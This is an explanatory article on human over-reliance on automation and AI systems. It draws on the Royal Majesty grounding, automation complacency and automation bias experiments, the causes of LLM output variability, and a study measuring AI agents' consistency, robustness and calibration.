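# Over-reliance on AI systems and users' dependence on their apparent consistency

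## What is over-reliance, and how does consistency bear on it?

Over-reliance on an AI system means accepting its incorrect output or giving it work it cannot do. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem since the 1980s, first in cockpits, factories and ships' bridges, and more recently among users of chatbots and other programs built on large language models (LLMs). Much of the problem arises because people who have seen a system behave well for a while expect it to continue, and so check it less. That expectation is often correct, but it fails when the system was never as consistent as it seemed, or when it changes without any visible sign.

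The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 is a clear case of over-reliance on a machine far simpler than a language model. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to the antenna of its satellite navigation (GPS) receiver came loose. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had set it up to do. It estimated the ship's position from the last known position, the heading and the speed, without accounting for sideways drift from wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed two small codes on a screen three inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to recognise the change, so it kept steering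 by the estimates as if they came from satellites. Wind and sea carried the ship off its track, and at 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers believed it to be. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the display. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. With the antenna gone, both figures came from the same compass and speed log, so they never drifted apart. A separate radio-based receiver, Loran-C, had the correct position at the site of the grounding, but nobody plotted from it. Near the coast, the chief officer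 took a radar target to be the buoy he expected, but it was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had because, he testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

The NTSB listed "the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first among the probable causes, followed by poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw and heard. It suggested that because the GPS had worked so well for three and a half years, the officers may have thought it unnecessary to keep using two independent sources of position, the traditional practice at sea.

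Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, judge the officers more kindly on the same evidence. They argue that the missed warnings look like warnings only to someone who knows how the voyage ended. In earlier faults, the ship's superstructure had blocked the satellite signal, the map on the radar screen had jumped about and the alarm had sounded. Their most useful observation is that these faults taught the officers that a jumping map meant bad data and, by extension, that a stable map meant good data. This time the position came from dead reckoning, which moves it smoothly, so the map stayed still. Their defence is weaker for the second officer's false report, which they explain as his way of confirming a position he was sure of. The rest of their defence is persuasive, because the officers' rule had fitted every GPS fault they had met.

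### Reliance, trust and four outcomes

Reliance is the behavior of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because setting the machine up takes longer. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the reverse case, in which a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending may still base a sentence on its score, either because there is no alternative or to pass on the responsibility.

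Whether an act of reliance was a mistake depends on whether the output was right. Eckhardt and colleagues' definitions yield four outcomes:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Older research on automation uses different words for the two errors. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They attributed disuse largely to false alarms. They used a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard to the effect on the people still doing it. The Royal Majesty case arguably involved some abuse too, because the installer had left the receiver's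 switch for a loud external alarm unconnected.

The table sorts decisions by how they turned out. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and a user cannot tell without checking which five answers are wrong, accepting everything produces five cases of over-reliance, and rejecting everything produces 95 cases of under-reliance. Only checking can reduce both numbers, but it takes time, so a sensible person may let some errors through when they would do little harm. Over-reliance in this sense is therefore not always careless, which is one reason some writers prefer to define it by the user's state of mind, as trust that exceeds what the system can do. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) defines it by behaviour, as users starting to accept incorrect outputs, which has the advantage that an observer can count cases.

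Cases of over-reliance are harder to count with a chatbot than with a warning light. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that an LLM's answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and that a user may accept its reasoning but reject its recommendation. For advice about a career or a marriage, there may be no correct answer to compare the LLM's answer with. In such cases, they propose asking whether the person achieved their goal.

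### Over-reliance and dependence

Over-reliance can take only a moment, as when a programmer pastes in generated code with a security hole or a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up. Dependence develops over a longer time. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" for failures of judgment in single instances and "overdependence" for the habit of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. Either can contribute to the other or occur alone.

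A survey of 119 software practitioners offers an example of dependence with apparently little over-reliance. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents mostly described LLMs as part of their daily routine, adopted because they save time. Many turned to the model before the documentation or a colleague, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of over-reliance, but they also said they still verified its output. These self-reports are limited evidence, since people who miss an error do not know that they missed it. Signs of addiction, meaning compulsive use that continues despite harm, were less common and mostly took the form of difficulty cutting down or some attachment to the tool.

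Attachment is a separate form of over-reliance. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), a paper on a questionnaire about dependence on LLMs, distinguishes instrumental dependence, where people need the model for tasks they could once do alone, from relational dependence, where they begin to prioritize their interactions with the model. A correct answer can meet an instrumental need in any tone, but tone may be most of what matters to someone with a relational need.

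Dependence isn't always harmful. Few people worry about having become slower at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. The harm from dependence on an LLM will likewise vary with how steady the LLM is, and "steady" can mean several things.

### What users take to be steady

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and gets the answer "one day." A week later, they ask again in the same words and get "three days." A language model doesn't normally give a fixed answer to a given question, though many people would assume that a computer does, as a calculator or database does.

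The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After "Cooked rice keeps in the fridge for", a model might assign 50 percent to "three", 20 percent to "four" and 15 percent to "one" (the figures are invented). Half of all users would then read "three" and about one in seven would read "one". Because the model continues from the chosen token, users who get "one" may also get a fluent paragraph on why a day is the limit. Developers can reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature; at zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, rewording the question changes the probabilities, and so does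 anything said earlier in the conversation.

Most of this variation is harmless rewording, and a system that never varies may still be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which covers AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Asking a chatbot the same question twice will therefore expose some of its errors but miss the ones it makes every time.

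Users also expect competence to carry over from one task to another. A chatbot might take a student through a page of calculus without a mistake, then miscount how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The mug question comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tasks that are easy for people but that at least one leading model had failed. People who can do calculus can also count mugs, so it feels safe to assume the same of a chatbot. That assumption is unsafe with LLMs, and the failures are now rare enough to surprise users. The five best models tested got 96 to 98 percent of such questions right on a single try.

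Users also get used to a chatbot's manner. Someone who talks to one most evenings may expect warm, joking replies, then one evening get short, formal ones because the company has put a new model behind the same name. Companies routinely make such replacements. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired one of the models they had used, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and routed requests for it to its successor.

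Between such changes, a system's manner is the easiest of these things to observe, but it is a poor guide to the others. Ibrahim and colleagues note that LLMs present invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, and users can mistake this fluency for reliability. The officers of the Royal Majesty faced much the same difficulty, because after the antenna failed, the receiver showed latitude and longitude in digits of the same size and style as before.

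### Why a good record is hard to use

A run of good behaviour is evidence of reliability. If a chatbot has answered 100 questions correctly, its error rate on similar questions is unlikely to be much above 3 percent, because a system with a 3 percent error rate would answer all 100 correctly only about one time in 20. A user who checked the next answer as carefully as the first would mostly be wasting effort.

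But the same run of successes removes the user's reasons to check. Once the user stops checking, new answers provide no further evidence of reliability, though they may look like more successes. On the Royal Majesty, each hourly plot for a day and a half appeared to confirm the ship's position, but none contained any independent information about it. The record also covers only the system and the kind of question that produced it. A general sense that the chatbot has been good so far lacks two properties a user would need, which Lee and See call functional and temporal specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it follows the abilities of particular parts or modes of a system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in those abilities from moment to moment.

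A more reliable system can let more errors through if its users stop checking. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 100 answers, and a wary user checks every answer and catches nine of them. One error gets through. If a better system makes only two errors in 100 answers but its user has stopped checking, both get through. The second user has saved a lot of work and may well prefer this arrangement. Parasuraman and Riley listed the reliability and consistency of automation among the things that affect how well people monitor it. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI improves, because the remaining errors will be more convincing and so harder to detect.

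## What did research on automation find about steady machines?

In the 1980s, people in aviation used the word "complacency" for pilots' failure to keep watching their instruments, but there was little experimental evidence that automation caused it. NASA used the word to sort incident reports and defined it partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone tested whether automation caused complacency, in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration that used a simulated air traffic control display. A computer flagged aircraft that might come too close to each other, but occasionally failed to flag a pair. The researchers expected people with the computer's help to miss more of those pairs than people working without it, but the results did not support this.

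The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues found the effect a few years later by giving people other work to do at the same time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people on a simple PC flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report to the US Navy, gives more detail on the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

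### The experiment

Each person did three jobs at once, in separate windows on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of its window. They kept the fuel in two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while the flow rates changed and a pump occasionally stopped for a minute. They also looked after four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wobbled around the middle. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a simulated aircraft fault made one pointer wobble around a point above or below the middle.

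The computer dealt with most of these faults. When it did, a red light came on and the pointer was back in place within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press the key for that gauge. If they did nothing, the pointer returned to normal with no message that they had missed a fault. The experimenters had warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they must catch what it missed. The experimenters had also told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

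Half of the participants had automation with a constant success rate. For some of them it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 percent), and for the rest it caught nine (56.25 percent). (Some later accounts give the lower rate as 52 percent, which does not match nine in 16.) For the other half of the participants, the automation alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone worked for a total of two hours over four sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

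People with the alternating automation caught 82 percent of the faults it missed, compared with 33 percent for people with the constant automation. Both groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the group that caught more faults had not neglected its other work. In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every fault whether or not the automation was constant. Having a single task probably explains the 1989 result, since Thackray and Touchstone's participants had only one display to watch.

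The figure of 33 percent covers people with a good machine and people with a poor one. Parasuraman and colleagues pooled them because their detection rates did not differ significantly, which the team found somewhat surprising. With only about six people at each level, a moderate difference could easily have escaped them. Pooling does make the main comparison fair, because the constant and alternating groups then faced the same average number of missed faults, 4.5 in every 16. From these numbers one can work out how many faults got past both the computer and the person:

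| Automation | Faults it missed, out of 16 | Share of those the person also missed | Share of all faults that nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, both levels pooled | 4.5 on average | 67% | 19% |
| Alternating | 4.5 on average | 18% | 5% |
| Constant at 87.5% | 2 | 67% (assumed) | 8% |
| Constant at 56.25% | 7 | 67% (assumed) | 29% |

The last two rows assume that the pooled rate held at both levels. If it did, more faults got past both machine and user with the steady machine that caught seven faults in eight than with the changeable machine that caught fewer than three in four. The steady machine would have done better only if its users had caught about 60 percent of the faults it missed, nearly twice the pooled rate. Its users did have an easier task, though, with two faults to deal with in each block, while users of the changeable machine had two in one block and seven in the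 next.

### Why would a steady machine make people miss more?

The team had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter afterwards strengthens that view. Langer thought that routine, repetition and very high or very low workload all encouraged this, and all of them can occur in a cockpit. In the experiment, a participant might see the computer correct a few pointers in the first minutes and conclude that the gauges don't need watching. The participant has no reason to reconsider if the computer misses two faults in every block, but does if the number rises from two to seven.

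During practice, when everyone did all three jobs by hand, both groups caught most of the faults. In the first ten minutes with automation, they did not differ significantly. After that, the alternating group improved quickly, passing 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group, which had the steady machine, stayed low. It seems that people relaxed soon after the computer took over, and that only the alternating group learned to watch it. An early commitment would produce this pattern. Under a rival account, "learned carelessness", each skipped check that does no harm makes the next one easier to skip, so we would expect a more gradual decline, which the results fit only loosely.

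The study did not test either account directly, because the team recorded which faults people caught and not what they believed about the machine. The design also made it hard for people to notice that they had become careless. Missed faults corrected themselves after ten seconds, so a person who caught one fault in three could easily have thought they were catching them all. When the automation finally shut down and people had to find every fault themselves, those who had used the steady machine improved but still did not catch up with the others.

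### Tests of the finding

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the experiment in 2004 with 24 new participants and an eye tracker that recorded where they looked 30 times a second. The people with the steady, good machine again did worst. Since their machine missed few faults, they might have done badly because people are poor at spotting rare events. To check this, Bagheri and Jamieson compared them with the alternating groups only in blocks where both machines missed two faults in 16. The alternating groups still caught far more of those faults.

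But the people with the steady but poor machine did about as well as the alternating groups. Steadiness seemed to do harm only when the machine was also good. Bagheri and Jamieson had not been able to reconstruct every detail of the original procedure, and they suspected that theirs differed in some way. Their result is still easier to believe than the original one, because someone who sees a machine miss seven faults every ten minutes has reason to keep watching it, whether or not the number changes. May and colleagues had also found, in 1993, that people caught more failures as reliability fell, although even with an unreliable machine they did worse than when they did the whole job by hand.

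The eye movements don't match any simple account of complacency. Users of the steady, reliable machine left longer gaps between looks at the gauges than the other groups. The gaps grew over the first half hour, but from the fourth block they shrank towards the other groups' level. These users also had the least confidence in their own monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that they knew the automation was imperfect, noticed few failures, and began to suspect they were missing some.

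In all these experiments the automation failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than any airline would accept from an autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to remain a problem with automation that works more than 99 percent of the time. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. Many participants missed the failure, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session than early.

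Some researchers expect a machine's first failure to be the most dangerous, because the user has never seen it go wrong. Slides on automation from the National Academies describe such a failure as a "black swan", a rare event that users do not think will happen to them, and give a Tesla crash as an example. The evidence is mixed on whether there is a first-failure effect, meaning that people respond worse to the first failure than to later ones. In its favour, Lee and Moray found in 1992 that even one failure could considerably reduce operators' trust, and people who have met failures in training check more afterwards. But users of the constant automation in the main experiment met failures in every block and went on missing most of them. Results may differ between experiments because people can learn only from the failures they notice.

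Professionals show the effect too. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed signs of complacency. In a 2001 study, pilots spotted fewer engine faults when a cockpit alerting system monitored the engines than when they did it themselves. In 2005, experienced air traffic controllers worked in a realistic simulation with a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. The device failed near the end, and considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict it missed than when they had worked without it.

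Singh, Tiwari and Singh examined whether longer practice would reduce complacency. They gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation before testing them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes from the research as a whole that simple practice does not overcome complacency in either novices or experts. A reliable machine works most of the time, so ordinary practice mainly gives people more of the experience that made them relax.

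### Is it a mistake to look away?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers and accident investigators used the word complacency. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, and it makes sense to look less often at something that rarely goes wrong. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove that they were careless. Proving that would require working out how often they should have looked and showing that they looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's usefulness in safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor design.

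Some arithmetic shows how strong the objection is. In the gauge experiment, each fault the machine missed stayed visible for ten seconds. A participant who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds and always recognised a visible fault would catch one in three of these faults, close to the constant group's result, with 20 looks per block. Looking every 12 seconds would catch five in six, close to the alternating group's result, with 50 looks. Those 30 extra looks would catch one more fault per block with the good machine, which misses two, and three or four more with the poor machine. Whether one fault is worth 30 looks depends on how much harm the fault would do and on what else the person could have been looking at.

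The alternating group monitored much better than the constant group and did no worse on the joystick or fuel tasks, so the constant group could apparently have checked the gauges more often without losing anything. The Toronto comparison supports this, since people caught more faults at the same failure rate when their machine had been less steady. This evidence is not conclusive, because people with the steady machine could not know how much they were missing, and the experimenters had told the original participants to concentrate elsewhere. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that firmer conclusions would need a comparison with the best possible pattern of looking, which they had not calculated.

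Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed failure is weak evidence of carelessness, but their argument is less reassuring than it may seem. To check a machine as often as they should, people need to know roughly how often it fails, and someone who rarely checks is unlikely to find out. If the machine becomes less reliable, they will keep checking at the old rate until they happen to notice. The officers of the Royal Majesty were in this position when their GPS receiver lost its antenna.

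### How far does trust explain it?

An obvious explanation for this is that people trust steady machines and therefore stop watching them. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir tried to describe how such trust develops, drawing on research on couples. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had proposed that trust in a partner rests first on predictability, the ability to foresee what the partner will do. Later it rests on dependability, a judgment that the partner is consistent by character, and finally on faith that the partner will come through in new situations. Similarly, a machine operator might first notice that a pump controller does the same thing every morning, then come to think of it as sound equipment, and eventually leave it alone during a kind of emergency it has never handled.

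Lee and See rework these ideas as three kinds of information a person can have about a machine. Performance is what the machine does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. People infer what they don't know. They see good performance and assume a sound process, or they know the purpose and assume the machine can achieve it. Lee and See add that trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile. The participants in the gauge experiments had little information beyond performance, and they saw only part of that.

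Muir also wrote about calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". They separate calibration from resolution, which is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. Suppose a manager has two forecasting programs, one right 95 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and trusts them almost equally. The manager's trust has poor resolution, because no single level of trust would suit both programs. In the alternating condition of the gauge experiment, trust with good resolution would have risen and fallen every ten minutes. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought something like this might have happened, but they did not ask participants about their trust.

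Bagheri and Jamieson asked participants after every session to rate their trust in the machine on a ten-point scale. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly, although their monitoring did. With 24 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference in trust. Across all participants, higher trust went with longer gaps between looks at the gauges (a correlation of 0.34) and with fewer failures caught (−0.39). These correlations account for only about 12 and 15 percent of the variation between people, so how much someone says they trust a machine is a weak predictor of how well they will watch it.

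Questionnaires about general attitudes do even worse. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a scale meant to measure "complacency potential", or general readiness to rely on automation. Lee and See report that people with high scores caught 53.4 percent of the failures of a machine with constant reliability, while people with low scores caught 18.7 percent, the opposite of what one would expect. They suggest, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, which would fit findings about trust between people.

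People can also misjudge how they would respond to automation. In one simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would only reduce an engine's power to idle in response to such an alert.

### Automation bias

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were still watching the machine, but they believed its alert and acted without giving enough weight to other evidence. This is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as those pilots did, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. For example, a writer might leave a misspelled name in a letter because the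 spell-checker did not underline it.

*Automation*, a report on decision aids in NASA's archive, recounts that designers introduced automated aids largely to reduce human error. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether the aids also led people to make errors they would not make alone. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes their experiment, in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. The students with the aid missed events when it failed to point them out, and some followed its advice when the gauges contradicted it. The researchers wrote that such aids do make people less vigilant.

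Skitka gave Aviation Today two explanations. People like to save mental effort, and an aid that is usually right makes that easy. They also tend to work less hard in a group, which psychologists call social loafing, and may treat the computer as another member. Other researchers add that people often believe a computer analyses data better than they can. This is true for many tasks, which makes the belief harder to argue with than laziness.

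How often each kind of error occurs depends heavily on the task. Two aviation studies found more errors of commission than of omission. Another found that people missed 55 percent of the events the automation failed to report, but never followed a false instruction. In one study, crews of two were no better than pilots flying alone at responding to problems that the automation had missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports automation bias in both novices and experts, and finds that training and instructions do not prevent it.

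The same review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. An error of omission can look exactly like complacency, since in both cases the machine gives no alert and the person does nothing. Errors of commission are more distinctive because the person may be paying full attention to the machine and too little to everything else.

### From gauges to chatbots

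Some of these findings carry over easily to language models. People often use a chatbot so that they can get on with something else, and the gauge experiments found complacency under that same condition. Errors of omission and commission also have close equivalents. A chatbot might summarise a lease and leave out the clause that lets the landlord raise the rent, and the tenant signs without reading the original. Or it might suggest a train that does not run on Sundays, and the traveller books a hotel for that trip even though the timetable is open in another tab. Like the participants who never learned which faults they had missed, the tenant may not hear about the clause for a year.

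The comparison is weaker for how visible a failure is. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see in a second whether the pointer is in the middle. Parasuraman and Riley include the visibility of a machine's state among the things that affect how well people monitor it, and by that standard the gauges were easy to monitor. A chatbot's errors are as fluent as its correct answers, so finding one may take ten minutes and some knowledge of the subject. Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore applies more strongly to chatbots. If it was questionable whether catching one more fault justified 30 quick looks, ten minutes of checking will often be too much for a question about dinner, though not for one about a drug dose.

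Older machines can also mask their failures. When an engine lost power on a China Airlines flight, the autopilot compensated by lowering one wing, so the aircraft kept flying steadily and the crew did not see the problem. When they disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and went into a steep descent. Tan et al. use the term "silent reliability degradation" for automation that gets worse without any indication that its state has changed. The operator has to infer the decline from a few scattered errors, some of them due to chance, while continuing the task. A chatbot user is in much the same position when their usual model gets worse at one kind of question.

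A chatbot also has no single success rate, because skill at one task does not reliably carry over to another. The gauge computer's success rate of 87.5 percent was meaningful because all the faults were alike. The machines in the laboratory research did only one thing, so the research gives little guidance on how people extend their trust from one kind of task to another.

The experiments also do not show that an erratic chatbot would keep its users alert. The alternating machine's failures were visible to anyone who looked, and there were seven in every second block. If a chatbot's failures are hard to recognise, it can be erratic without seeming so, and its users may relax just as they would with a steady one. In this research, "constant" meant only that the computer missed the same number of faults in every block. It could still correct a displaced pointer and ignore a similar one a few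 minutes later. The experiments therefore tested a steady rate of success rather than consistent responses to similar faults, and we can only guess what they imply for a system that gives different answers to the same question.

Monitoring gauges also differs from using a chatbot in its timing. A fault on the gauges lasted ten seconds, so a participant who was looking elsewhere could miss it. A chatbot's answer comes at the user's request and stays on the screen until the user is ready. The user's difficulty is usually deciding whether to check an answer that looks fine, rather than keeping watch for hours, so the students with their computer aid are a better model for chatbot users than the people watching the four gauges. An AI agent that works for hours while its user does something else is closer to the gauges, except that a quick look at it may not reveal whether anything has gone wrong.

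## How consistent are today's AI systems?

The best models now give the same answer to short, simple questions nearly every time. They are less consistent on long tasks that involve tools, in long conversations, and when a request is reworded. Users who ask each question only once cannot see this difference in consistency.

### Why the same request gets different answers

Much of the variation comes from sampling, but answers vary even when developers turn it off by setting the temperature to zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to the way computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The chips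 that run language models keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few.

That order depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many people's requests as one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The same question can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at noon and at midnight. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from a different word. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

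When sampling is on, rounding matters most when several next tokens are plausible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding significantly affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect on those close to 0 or 1. Engineers can remove the effect by making the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, but this slows the model down. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for LMSYS's version, compared with 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's.

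Even a perfectly repeatable service could answer a reworded question differently. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found some variation at temperature zero and markedly more when the experimenters altered the input. The company also puts its own instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's message, and the software may add notes from earlier chats or passages from documents. Two colleagues who type the same sentence may therefore send the model quite different texts.

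AI agents vary more because each step depends on the one before. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of an agent that, given the same customer message, might ask a clarifying question on one run, look up the account on another and recommend passing the case to a person on a third. A small difference in the tokens drawn can lead it to take different steps. The databases and websites that an agent consults also change between runs, which no model setting can prevent.

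### Two agents that are right 90 percent of the time

A success rate shows how often an agent fails but not whether it fails on the same tasks each time. To capture this, the Princeton University team behind *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* averages the score (2p − 1)², where p is again the share of runs that succeed on a task, over all T tasks:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

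Suppose two agents each do ten bookkeeping jobs a month for a small firm. Agent A gets the same nine right every month and always gets the tenth wrong, which is converting foreign invoices. Agent B has a 90 percent chance of getting any job right in any month. Agent A scores 1, because (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² both equal 1. Agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every job. The other figures here assume that Agent B's failures are independent of each other:

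| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance that all ten jobs are right in a given month | 0% | 35% |
| Share of jobs it gets right five months running | 90% | 59% |
| Share of jobs it gets right at least once in two tries | 90% | 99% |

The firm's owner needs to catch Agent A's mistake only once. After that, they can convert the invoices by hand and leave the other nine jobs to the agent. Until they catch it, the books are wrong every month, and running the agent again will never reveal the problem.

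The owner cannot safely stop checking any of Agent B's jobs. Agent B has about a one in three chance of converting the invoices correctly ten months in a row, and the owner might then reasonably conclude that it no longer needs checking, but the chance of an error in the eleventh month is still one in ten.

But Agent B's errors are easier to expose. If the owner runs each job twice, the two results will disagree at least 18 percent of the time, and both will be wrong only 1 percent of the time. Agent B is also the better choice when a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that can be tested, because a second try will usually fix a failure. Agent A is safer for someone who has stopped checking, provided they found the bad job before they stopped.

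### How reliability moved as accuracy rose

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and excluded the rest because they contained errors. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

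Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. (Figures from early drafts of the study are too low, because the original formula gave zero to any task with mixed results.) The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87. The least accurate agent solved only 17 percent of tasks but still scored 0.80, mainly because it failed consistently. Running each task only five times also makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. Agent B's expected score in such a test would be 0.71 rather than 0.64, because an agent that fails one time in ten will often succeed five times in a row.

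Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, such as searching or opening a file, but in a different order. The time and computing they used also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The team suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

Robustness, the second part of the reliability score, covers how well an agent copes when conditions change. Most agents coped well when the team made tools fail or changed the data format, but rewording the instructions affected them more. The team had another model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original. These ratios ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent succeeded about a quarter less often on the paraphrases.

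The third part, predictability, concerns whether an agent can detect its own failures. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Newer models are much better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their average success rate. They have improved less at discrimination, which is giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to the ones they got wrong. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent, which solved 80 percent of tasks, scored 0.54. A user could estimate from its ratings roughly how many answers to distrust, but would get almost no help in identifying which answers those were.

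The team averages these three parts into one score and concludes that over 24 months accuracy rose rapidly but reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

How small the reliability gains look depends partly on how they are measured. From the bottom to the top of the tracker's ranking, accuracy rises from 17 to 75 percent, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But over the same range, failures fall by about 70 percent and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by nearly 60 percent. Robustness was high even for the weakest agent, which left the combined reliability score less room to rise. On these figures, reliability lags behind accuracy, but by less than the headline suggests.

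Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, a summary of the draft study for general readers, that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think going from 90 to 99 percent reliability is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. They also consider the objection that unpredictable errors stop mattering once they are rare enough, and answer that an agent working alone on something important would need to be right between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time. That standard seems fair for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, but needlessly strict for an assistant whose drafts somebody reads.

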